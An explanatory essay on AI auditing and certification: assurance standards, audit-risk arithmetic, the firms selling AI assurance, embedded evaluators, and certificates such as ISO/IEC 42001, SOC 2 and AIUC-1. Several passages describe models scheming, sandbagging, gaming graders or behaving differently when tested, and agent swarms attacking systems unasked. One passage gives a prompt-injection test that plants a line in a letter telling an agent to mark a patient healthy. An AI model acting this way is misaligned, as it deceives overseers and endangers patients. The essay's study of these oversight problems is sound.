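# Whether third-party assurance firms can certify AI systems more competent than their auditors

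## What does an auditor or certifier promise?

In third-party assurance, an independent party checks somebody else's claim and tells outsiders whether they can rely on it. It gathers evidence, compares it with set criteria and publishes a conclusion. Accountants do this for company reports, and certification bodies do it for food, factories and information security. Both now do it for AI systems, as do younger firms that specialise in testing them. The customers are mostly AI companies, which want to reassure users, insurers, investors and regulators who cannot inspect the systems themselves.

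An accountant who audits a chain of shops generally understands shopkeeping well enough to follow the books. The strongest AI systems, however, already outperform the people who examine them in some fields, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that many experts expect such systems to surpass humans at most tasks within a few years. Whether an outside firm can certify a system more capable than its own staff depends first on what a certificate promises, which is narrower than the word "certified" suggests.

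### Why people pay for a stranger's opinion

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after buying and using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Gluten-free bread is one, because a customer with coeliac disease cannot taste gluten and may never trace later symptoms to a contaminated loaf. Car repair is the usual example. The owner cannot tell whether the car needed the new part and, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), still worries about it after paying. Most goods are easier to judge. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which the buyer can judge by drinking it.

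Customers cannot check much of what an AI company says about itself. A hospital that licenses an AI system can see whether the answers look sensible, but not how well the developer guards the system against theft or whether it ran the safety tests it describes. Publishing more information helps only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to keep many of these details confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them.

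Assurance is the usual remedy when buyers cannot judge a product's quality. But the auditor's opinion is also a credence good, because buyers who cannot judge the product cannot judge the inspection either.

### Three parties and a yardstick

Accountants who give opinions on something other than past accounts can work to an international standard called ISAE 3000. The UK version is *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)*, issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors. Every engagement under it has at least three parties. If a bakery's bread is being examined, the bakery is the *auditee* because it answers for the bread. An examiner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, and shoppers or the supermarket that stocks the loaves rely on it. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says that either the bakery or the people relying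 on the conclusion may hire the examiner, who has to demonstrate independence in both cases.

A company's own staff can do much of the same checking, but outsiders give their findings less weight. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes this partly to how differently companies run their internal AI audits and how rarely they share the results.

An examiner first needs criteria, the benchmarks for judging the claim. To check that bread is "gluten-free", for example, an inspector needs a limit, say 20 milligrams of gluten per kilogram of bread, and a way of measuring it. Otherwise, two careful inspectors could test the same loaf and disagree without either being wrong. The FRC gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might measure it by the number of complaints it resolved, another by repeat purchases in the three months after a sale, and the same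 shop could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

So an examiner must have suitable criteria before taking the job. The FRC asks that the criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers of the report. Unless a law compels the work, an examiner who cannot find such criteria must not treat it as an assurance engagement. ICAEW adds that the examiner must be able to picture a typical reader, even when the report is published directly on a website, because otherwise the examiner cannot judge whether the criteria are suitable.

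An examiner who has good criteria for only part of a subject may still give an opinion on that part. This matters for AI because there are no settled criteria for judging whether a system is safe. A firm may instead confirm something narrower, such as that the developer ran the tests listed in its own policy. Even when the report is accurate, a hurried reader can mistake it for a judgment on whether the system is safe.

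### From a test to an accreditation

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, and the bakery helps to keep them apart.

A laboratory that measures the gluten in a loaf is doing an *evaluation*, which tells the baker something about that one loaf on that day. Brundage and colleagues use the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it, such as a set of tasks that show whether a system can break into a computer network.

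An *audit* covers more than a test does. The examiner visits the bakery, reads the delivery notes, watches the staff clean the mixers, perhaps orders some laboratory tests, and compares all of it with the standard. The laboratory's result is only part of the evidence. An AI audit likewise examines records, staff and working practices as well as the technology, so a company can have many test scores without having been audited.

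After reaching a conclusion, the auditor or certifier formally issues it in a signed statement, a step called *attestation*. The European data project Gaia-X, in *Attestation*, reproduces the definition from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets the field's vocabulary. According to a note to that definition, the signed statement conveys assurance but does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee, which may surprise some buyers.

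In *certification*, a third party attests that a product, process or organisation meets published requirements. Often a different body writes those requirements. ISO, the international standards organisation, issues no certificates and sends enquirers to outside certification bodies.

In *accreditation*, another body examines the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for a given task, such as checking food for allergens. The trade offers this to shoppers who cannot judge the inspection themselves. But the accreditor may never examine the bread, so accreditation is evidence about the certifier and only indirectly about the product. The shopper relies on the accreditor's view of the certifier, whose own view rests on the bakery's records and a few loaves.

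Some services look like assurance but fall short of it. In what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, the client and the firm decide in advance what the firm will check, and the firm reports its findings without drawing a conclusion. One example is a report that only lists the gluten readings of twelve loaves. Another is a report that lists an AI system's test scores and leaves the reader to decide what they mean.

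### How sure, and in what words

The FRC recognises two levels of assurance. Under *reasonable assurance*, the examiner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states an opinion outright. The model wording, adapted to the bakery, is "In our opinion, the bakery has complied, in all material respects, with the gluten-free standard." A departure from the standard is material if it is big enough to sway the people who rely on the report.

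*Limited assurance* takes less work. The examiner may rely on questions to staff, test fewer items, and accept a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is worded as a double negative, saying that after the work described in the report, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the bakery has failed to comply. The FRC requires the examiner to warn readers that this gives substantially lower assurance, and to describe the work in some detail, because the level can range from clearly more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable. The two conclusions sound much alike to a casual reader, but the limited one covers only what the examiner noticed, so its value depends on the examiner's effort and ability to notice problems.

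Neither level of assurance amounts to certainty, because examiners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. They also usually cannot quantify the assurance they give.

They can also decline to give a clean conclusion, in three ways. If only the seeded rolls exceed the gluten limit, the inspector gives a *qualified* opinion, which states that the bakery complies "except for" the rolls. If contamination runs through the whole range, the inspector gives an *adverse* opinion, which states that the bakery does not comply. If a fire has destroyed the purchasing records and the inspector cannot form a view of the business as a whole, the inspector issues a *disclaimer*, which expresses no conclusion. Missing evidence about the rolls alone would lead only to a qualification. If the bakery says in advance that it will bar the inspector from the mixing room,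 and this looks certain to end in a disclaimer, the FRC's rule is to refuse the engagement, again unless a law requires it.

### The arithmetic of a missed fault

Auditors have a simple model of how a false claim gets past them. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, defines its parts in PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010). *Inherent risk* is how prone a claim is to serious error before anyone applies any checks; it is high for a gluten-free bakery that also handles wheat. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own checks will fail to prevent or catch the error. *Detection risk* is the chance that the examiner's procedures will miss it as well. Multiplied together, they give the *audit risk*, the chance that a serious error survives to the end and the examiner signs anyway:

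audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The examiner can only assess the bakery's inherent risk and control risk, but can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work. Suppose the examiner will tolerate an audit risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Then detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%.

Of a hundred such bakeries, eighty would sell contaminated bread without any checks. Their own controls fix half of those, leaving forty. If only five of the original hundred may go undetected, the examiner has to catch thirty-five of the forty. The *detection rate*, the probability that an examination finds a serious fault that is present, must therefore be at least 87.5%. Shoppers might care instead about how many clean certificates are wrong. If the examiner never fails a sound bakery, sixty-five bakeries get a clean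 certificate, and five of those certificates, or one in thirteen, are wrong.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, plans its work this way. In the ECA's *Assurance model*, audit risk is normally 5%, and auditors read the required sample size off a table. The minimum is 30 items where inherent risk is "not high" (0.6) and the controls are excellent (0.15), rising to 150 where inherent risk is high and the controls are poor or untested.

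Most auditors would treat these figures as aids to judgement. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, cautions that a more detailed version of the model is not meant as a complete mathematical formula. Detection risk, by definition, concerns faults that have already got past the company's own checks, and those are likely to be harder to find. An examiner who estimates the risk from a good record on easy faults will set it too low.

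### The examiner who does not recognise the fault

The ECA responds to higher risk by checking more items. That works when the danger is that an error lies outside the sample. The PCAOB also describes "nonsampling risk", where an auditor "may fail to recognize misstatements included in documents that he examines". Examining every document would not help with that.

An inspector who works from delivery notes but does not know that barley malt contains gluten will read every note, see malt on many of them and still pass the bakery. If 40% of the faults still present in the forty bad bakeries are of kinds this inspector does not recognise, sixteen of those bakeries will pass however long the inspector stays. Audit risk then cannot fall below 16%, more than three times the target, and about one clean certificate in five is wrong.

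An inspector who spots the malt but keeps quiet to avoid losing the client issues the same false certificate. This inspector lacks independence, which more training in cereals would not fix.

The PCAOB holds that good planning, supervision and management can make nonsampling risk negligible, and its version of the risk model assumes that they have done so. (An amended version of its paragraph on this risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.) The assumption seems fair for bread and ledgers, because somebody at the firm knows the subject, including details such as malt, and can teach the others. The FRC also requires the partner in charge to know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, though the partner may call on experts.

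With AI, there may be no colleague who has the expertise the examiner lacks. When a system's ability in some field exceeds that of the people judging its work, a difference called the *skill gap* here, they can look at a flawed program or argument and see nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to make this worse, since such systems may deliberately give deceptive answers or underperform. The examiner is then in much the same position as the shopper, unable to judge the goods even after a close look. The proper response would be a disclaimer, but only an examiner who realises what they are missing can give one. An examiner who does not could truthfully sign the limited conclusion that nothing had come to their attention. It is unclear which claims about such a system an examiner can still check, and how anyone else would find out if the examiner had got it wrong.

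## Who sells AI assurance, and who is asking for it?

Firms that sell AI assurance come from accountancy, IT security and AI research. Accountants know how to gather evidence and sign an opinion that strangers will rely on, security assessors know how to check a software company's controls, and researchers know how AI models behave. A firm that is good at one of these is often inexperienced in another. These gaps matter more now that six makers of frontier AI and its hardware have promised to hire outside examiners by the end of 2026.

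### Accountants and security assessors

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) already audit most of the world's largest companies. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that they planned to sell assurance on AI too. PwC's British firm launched a service in July 2025, followed by KPMG in September and EY in April 2026.

These firms have staff in most countries and long-established rules on independence. Protecting their reputation can also be a strong incentive to audit carefully. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a group that campaigns for AI legislation, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had signed off Enron's books.

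An accountant's training suits checking claims about an organisation. It takes little knowledge of neural networks to establish that a developer ran the tests set out in its policy before a release, or that the responsible manager read the results. Claims about the model are harder to check. If a developer says its model would not help a novice make a pathogen, somebody has to judge whether the tests behind that claim were any good, and an accounting firm would normally have to bring in specialists to do that.

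Schellman, an American cybersecurity assessment firm, comes from the IT side. Its chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), argues in *Schellman CEO* that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, and assurance professionals, who have experience with governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter entry rules, but the point still seems right.

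SOC 2 reports give firms like Schellman a convenient way into the market. Many business customers already ask software suppliers for one of these reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how the supplier protects their data. The AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, now has a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that wants to insure AI agents as well as certify them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as handling refunds.) Desai says the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, and repeats the technical tests every quarter as risks change.

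So a supplier can buy the AI certificate alongside a report it probably needed anyway. Quarterly tests also suit a product that its maker may update several times between annual audits. But Desai adds that better methods alone cannot make an assessment credible, because the assessors still have to show that they are expert and independent.

### The researchers who test frontier models

A few small research organisations know the strongest models much better than the accountants do. METR, a nonprofit, is probably the most prominent. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whole companies instead of one model at a time. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used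 and monitored AI internally and the pace of progress.

METR added its own tests and the findings of a recent project in which its testers worked inside a company. It then wrote a private report for each participant, let the participants decide which non-public facts it could disclose, and published a public report. It designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of product launches. An inspection tied to launches could miss a model that a company uses for its own research and never sells.

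Apollo Research studies whether models might secretly work against their developers (scheming). Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier projects with OpenAI. In one, they stress-tested OpenAI's training to prevent scheming. Another showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. A third found that during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for. A tester who did not know about these effects could easily assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well outside it.

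Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates AI incidents and builds tools for analysing what agents do. Like METR and Apollo, it mostly produces evaluations and research findings. These can be more informative than an accountant's opinion about the same model, but they seldom end in a signed conclusion on whether a published standard has been met, and a hospital or a bank may not know how to use them. Evaluators have started to agree on some rules for their work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for such work, and Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions it works under.

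Even specialists have trouble knowing whether their tests work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, notes that despite much research it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. It adds that people disagree about which risks are key and how they might arise. Hiring from METR would make an accounting firm better at this work, but the firm would still lack a settled method.

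### Buyers, insurers and state law

Much of the everyday demand comes from companies choosing an AI supplier. Desai writes that their executives need to know who performed an assessment, whether those people had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Desai also warns that if only large developers can afford an assessment, smaller firms will go without and leave gaps across the market.

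Insurers have a different reason to care, since they must estimate how often an agent they cover will make costly mistakes, and they lose money if the estimate is too low. An auditor usually collects the same fee whether or not the client later has an accident. This difference is a good argument for linking certificates to insurance, as AIUC does. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because an insurer has few past claims to learn from and could collect premiums for years before discovering that the price was wrong.

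Lawmakers want outside assessment partly because they do not trust companies to evaluate their own systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology says outside assessments could have fewer conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of expertise than internal reviews.

Illinois has gone furthest among the states that the Transparency Coalition describes. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires developers of frontier AI to have an independent third-party audit every year, and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish an annually updated framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems from attack and govern themselves. They must issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, and must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk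 assessments.

Auditors could take their criteria from the developer's published framework. The Transparency Coalition says that the only generally recognised framework for AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST, the US standards agency, released in 2023. A developer's framework is more specific, so an auditor can compare the promises in it with the developer's records. However, the developer chooses what to promise. If it promises too little, an auditor could truthfully report that it kept every promise while the model remained dangerous.

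The Transparency Coalition, which commented on the Illinois bill as lawmakers drafted it, expects auditors of AI companies to work much as accounting firms do, but on technical and legal questions. Measures in California and Virginia address standards, registration and licensing for the auditors themselves.

### Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Amodei feared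 that a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

The plan's first step is to put "embedded evaluators" in every frontier AI company. A team from an outside organisation, such as METR, would have ongoing access much like an employee's. It would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as their developers intend. It would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff.

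The later steps in Amodei's proposal depend on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside each AI company. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and he wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company that slows down would need to know that its rivals are doing the same, and the evaluators could tell it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for the others, and called on governments to require them at other companies.

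The terms are generous compared with earlier outside testing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. By October, a METR team of six was working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. However, Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

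Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company did not simply publish more. Some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

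Giving evaluators the same access as employees would solve only part of the problem. They could learn what the employees know, which would be a great improvement on a few weeks with a finished model. But access doesn't narrow the skill gap between people and the system, so a model that can deceive the employees may deceive the evaluators too.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed putting embedded evaluators into law. Its outline for legislation on frontier AI has five principles, including one on embedded evaluators and another on testing and auditing.

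### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump wants the federal government to call AI "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements.

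The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that any problems it finds get fixed. Third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all three and oversees the fixes.

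Large companies arrange their financial controls in similar layers, so that one layer may catch a fault that the previous one missed. But in the arithmetic of audit risk, extra layers multiply the protection only if they tend to miss different things. Four groups that all miss the same clever deception would give little more protection than one.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation made to look formal, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

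Desai's main complaint is that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise, one by commissioning a thorough examination and the other by commissioning a brief one from a firm that helped design the controls. Readers of the two reports might not see the difference.

The accord also had no deadlines until the White House announced some after officials met the six companies on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls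 and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Under this schedule, an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls under audit, whereas the FRC wants criteria in place first. The board committees may also meet in January before any external auditor has results. An early start could still be useful if the auditors help identify missing standards, but auditors who help write the standards will later be judging partly their own work.

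### Who has signed up so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have named outside examiners and linked them to the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced four of them. The main arrangements are these:

| Company | Examiner | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, whose results METR will publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Tests of models and safeguards, and assessments of alignment |
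| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a further test of its monitoring planned |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, to monitor and correct training |

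Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's largest commitment is to Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

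On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

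Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks on site from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, transcripts and safety documents. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI will see the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

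Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can tell readers what access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

Apollo has six people and four months for its work with OpenAI. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell its readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

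Of these engagements, Apollo's looks most like assurance as accountants understand it, because it starts from claims that somebody else can rely on. OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims are clear enough to be shown false, but nobody has published criteria for how strong a test has to be. A model skilled enough to hide an attempt could also make the claim about internal use look true.

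Goodfire's work looks least like assurance. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders would have little to rely on.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it and picked credible partners, but he says it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, though the pilot probably meets the weaker wording of the White House accord, which requires no particular level of access.

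Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named an external auditor yet. The specialists may be busy, since their teams are small and METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The big accounting and consulting firms could supply more people by 31 December, but many of them would be new to frontier models.

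## What does each kind of AI certificate vouch for?

Few of the certificates sold today concern frontier models directly. Most go to companies that build products with AI. Depending on the certificate, the examiner looks at the company's management, its IT controls or one particular AI agent, and much less often at how well the system does its job.

For example, a hypothetical company sells an AI system that reads chest scans for lung cancer, books follow-up scans and drafts letters to patients. In the company's own trials, the system finds more cancers than the doctors on its staff. A hospital considering buying the system asks which certificates the company holds.

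### How the company manages its AI

The scan company might start with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs its AI. The company has to assess its AI's risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, and the company records which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

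The company then asks certification bodies for proposals. startiso's *Module 5*, an anonymous online guide, suggests approaching three to five. The company tells each one which parts of the business it wants covered, and each certifier estimates how many days the audit will take. Certifiers have their own standard to follow, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025. The hospital should read the certificate's scope carefully, because it may cover the team that develops the scan reader but not the team that installs it.

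The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the audit has two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reviews the management system's documents and design. That would mean reading the company's AI policy, risk assessment and list of controls, and judging whether the company is ready for Stage 2.

Stage 2 usually follows one to three months later, by startiso's estimate, and tests whether the company does what its documents describe. The auditor might pick the latest release of the scan reader, ask for the test results, check who approved them, and ask an engineer what happened after a hospital complained. If company policy requires every release to find at least 90% of the cancers in a test set, the auditor checks, without reading any scans, that the company ran the test and did not ship a version that scored 88%.

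A company that passes both stages receives a certificate valid for three years, and the certifier returns every year for a surveillance audit. This audit takes 30–40% as long as Stage 2, according to startiso. Each time, the certifier examines different parts of the management system and checks the company's fixes for earlier problems. It can suspend the certificate if it finds major failings or the company stops cooperating.

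Some certifiers have issued one-year certificates instead, partly to make sure clients paid for the next visit. In March 2026 European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, ruled in *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* that this breaks the certification rules. So a hospital that sees an expiry date in 2029 should still ask when the last surveillance visit took place.

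All of this certifies a process, which is useful because a company that tests every release and follows up complaints will probably catch more faults than one that does neither. Certifying performance would mean establishing how often the system is right, on which patients and by what measure. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no accuracy figure, so the company chose both the 90% target and the scans in the test set. If all the scans came from one hospital's newest machines, the system might do much worse on scans from older machines elsewhere. A careful auditor might ask about that, but could still truthfully find that the company had followed its procedure.

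Certifiers also seem to treat ISO/IEC 42001 certification as different from testing a client's models. When Coalfire (2025), an American certification body, won accreditation for the standard, it launched a package that combined certification with separate tests of the client's models.

### Controls at a service company

The hospital will probably also want a SOC 2 report, which is strictly speaking an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. It can cover a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Security is compulsory, and the company decides whether to include the other four.

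A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. To test this, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check how quickly the company closed their accounts. The report has no expiry date, but customers usually expect a new one every year. Customers should also read it, because an accountant can issue a report with an adverse opinion and the company can still truthfully say it has one.

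"Processing integrity" concerns whether the system handles data completely, accurately and on time, as the company intended. It doesn't mean that the AI gives right answers, though it is easy to read it that way. The scan company could do well on it by showing that the system reads every scan that arrives and files each result under the right patient, even if some of the readings are wrong.

In *AI Accuracy*, the accounting firm Sensiba similarly says that SOC reports in general focus on IT controls and were not designed to validate an AI system's accuracy. The gap is real, though Sensiba has a reason to stress it because the firm sells an alternative, a report on agreed-upon procedures.

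The AICPA wants the SOC 2 criteria to address AI more explicitly. A draft that it opened for comment in October 2026 would add "points of focus" on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, the risks of automated decisions, and attempts to manipulate a model through its prompts or corrupt its training data. Points of focus help an accountant apply a criterion, but the accountant does not have to address each one. Under the new ones, an accountant might ask whether the scan company monitors its model for drops in accuracy, which would be useful but is still a question about a control.

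Umesh reports that comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also proposed updating the criteria for describing a company's system in the report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). A clear description matters more now that companies can use AI almost anywhere. KPMG tells auditors to look for AI in the service itself, in the operation of controls and among suppliers.

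### Attacks on an AI agent

AIUC-1 addresses the AI's behaviour more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Its more than 50 controls apply to a particular agent in use, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation. The controls cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and works with the client to close them. It then runs technical tests on the agent. Finally, an independent auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

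The tests check for invented facts, data leaks, harmful answers, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. To test the scan company's agent, a tester might add a line to a referral letter telling the agent to record the patient as healthy, and see whether it does. A tester might also pose as a patient and ask for a neighbour's results, or try to get the agent to cancel someone else's follow-up scan.

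An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would more likely ask whether the company had tested for such attacks and what it did about the results, whereas AIUC carries out the attacks itself. AIUC's testers can recognise most of these failures, such as a leaked medical record, without knowing how to read a chest scan. They would need that skill to spot a missed tumour, but the standard's tests are mostly for faults that any agent might have, whatever its profession.

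KPMG, which itself sells AI assurance, won AIUC-1 certification for the agent platform aIQ Capture in August 2026 after more than 900 technical tests. KPMG's announcement (2026) does not give the number of failures, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how demanding the tests were or how well the agent did.

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and keeping it requires new technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company with a certified agent. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest and find out which model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

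That advice matters because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser notes, the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. The scan company could put forward the part that drafts letters and leave out the part that reads scans. Zeltser also warns that a vendor can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. For instance, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance, which raises doubts about its independence, however skilled its testers are.

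*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC called their pairing of SOC 2 with AIUC-1, announced in October 2026, the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The two halves fit together well, since an accountant can check which employees have access to patients' records and AIUC can check whether a stranger can get the agent to reveal them. But "comprehensive" seems overstated, because the scan company's biggest business risk is probably a missed cancer, and neither half would measure how often that happens.

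### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 are voluntary. The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, but it lets many providers assess themselves. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. When the Act requires an outside assessor, a *notified body* does the assessment. This is a certification body that an EU country has designated for such work.

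| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions | The provider may do it if it has fully applied the official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product | 2 August 2028 |

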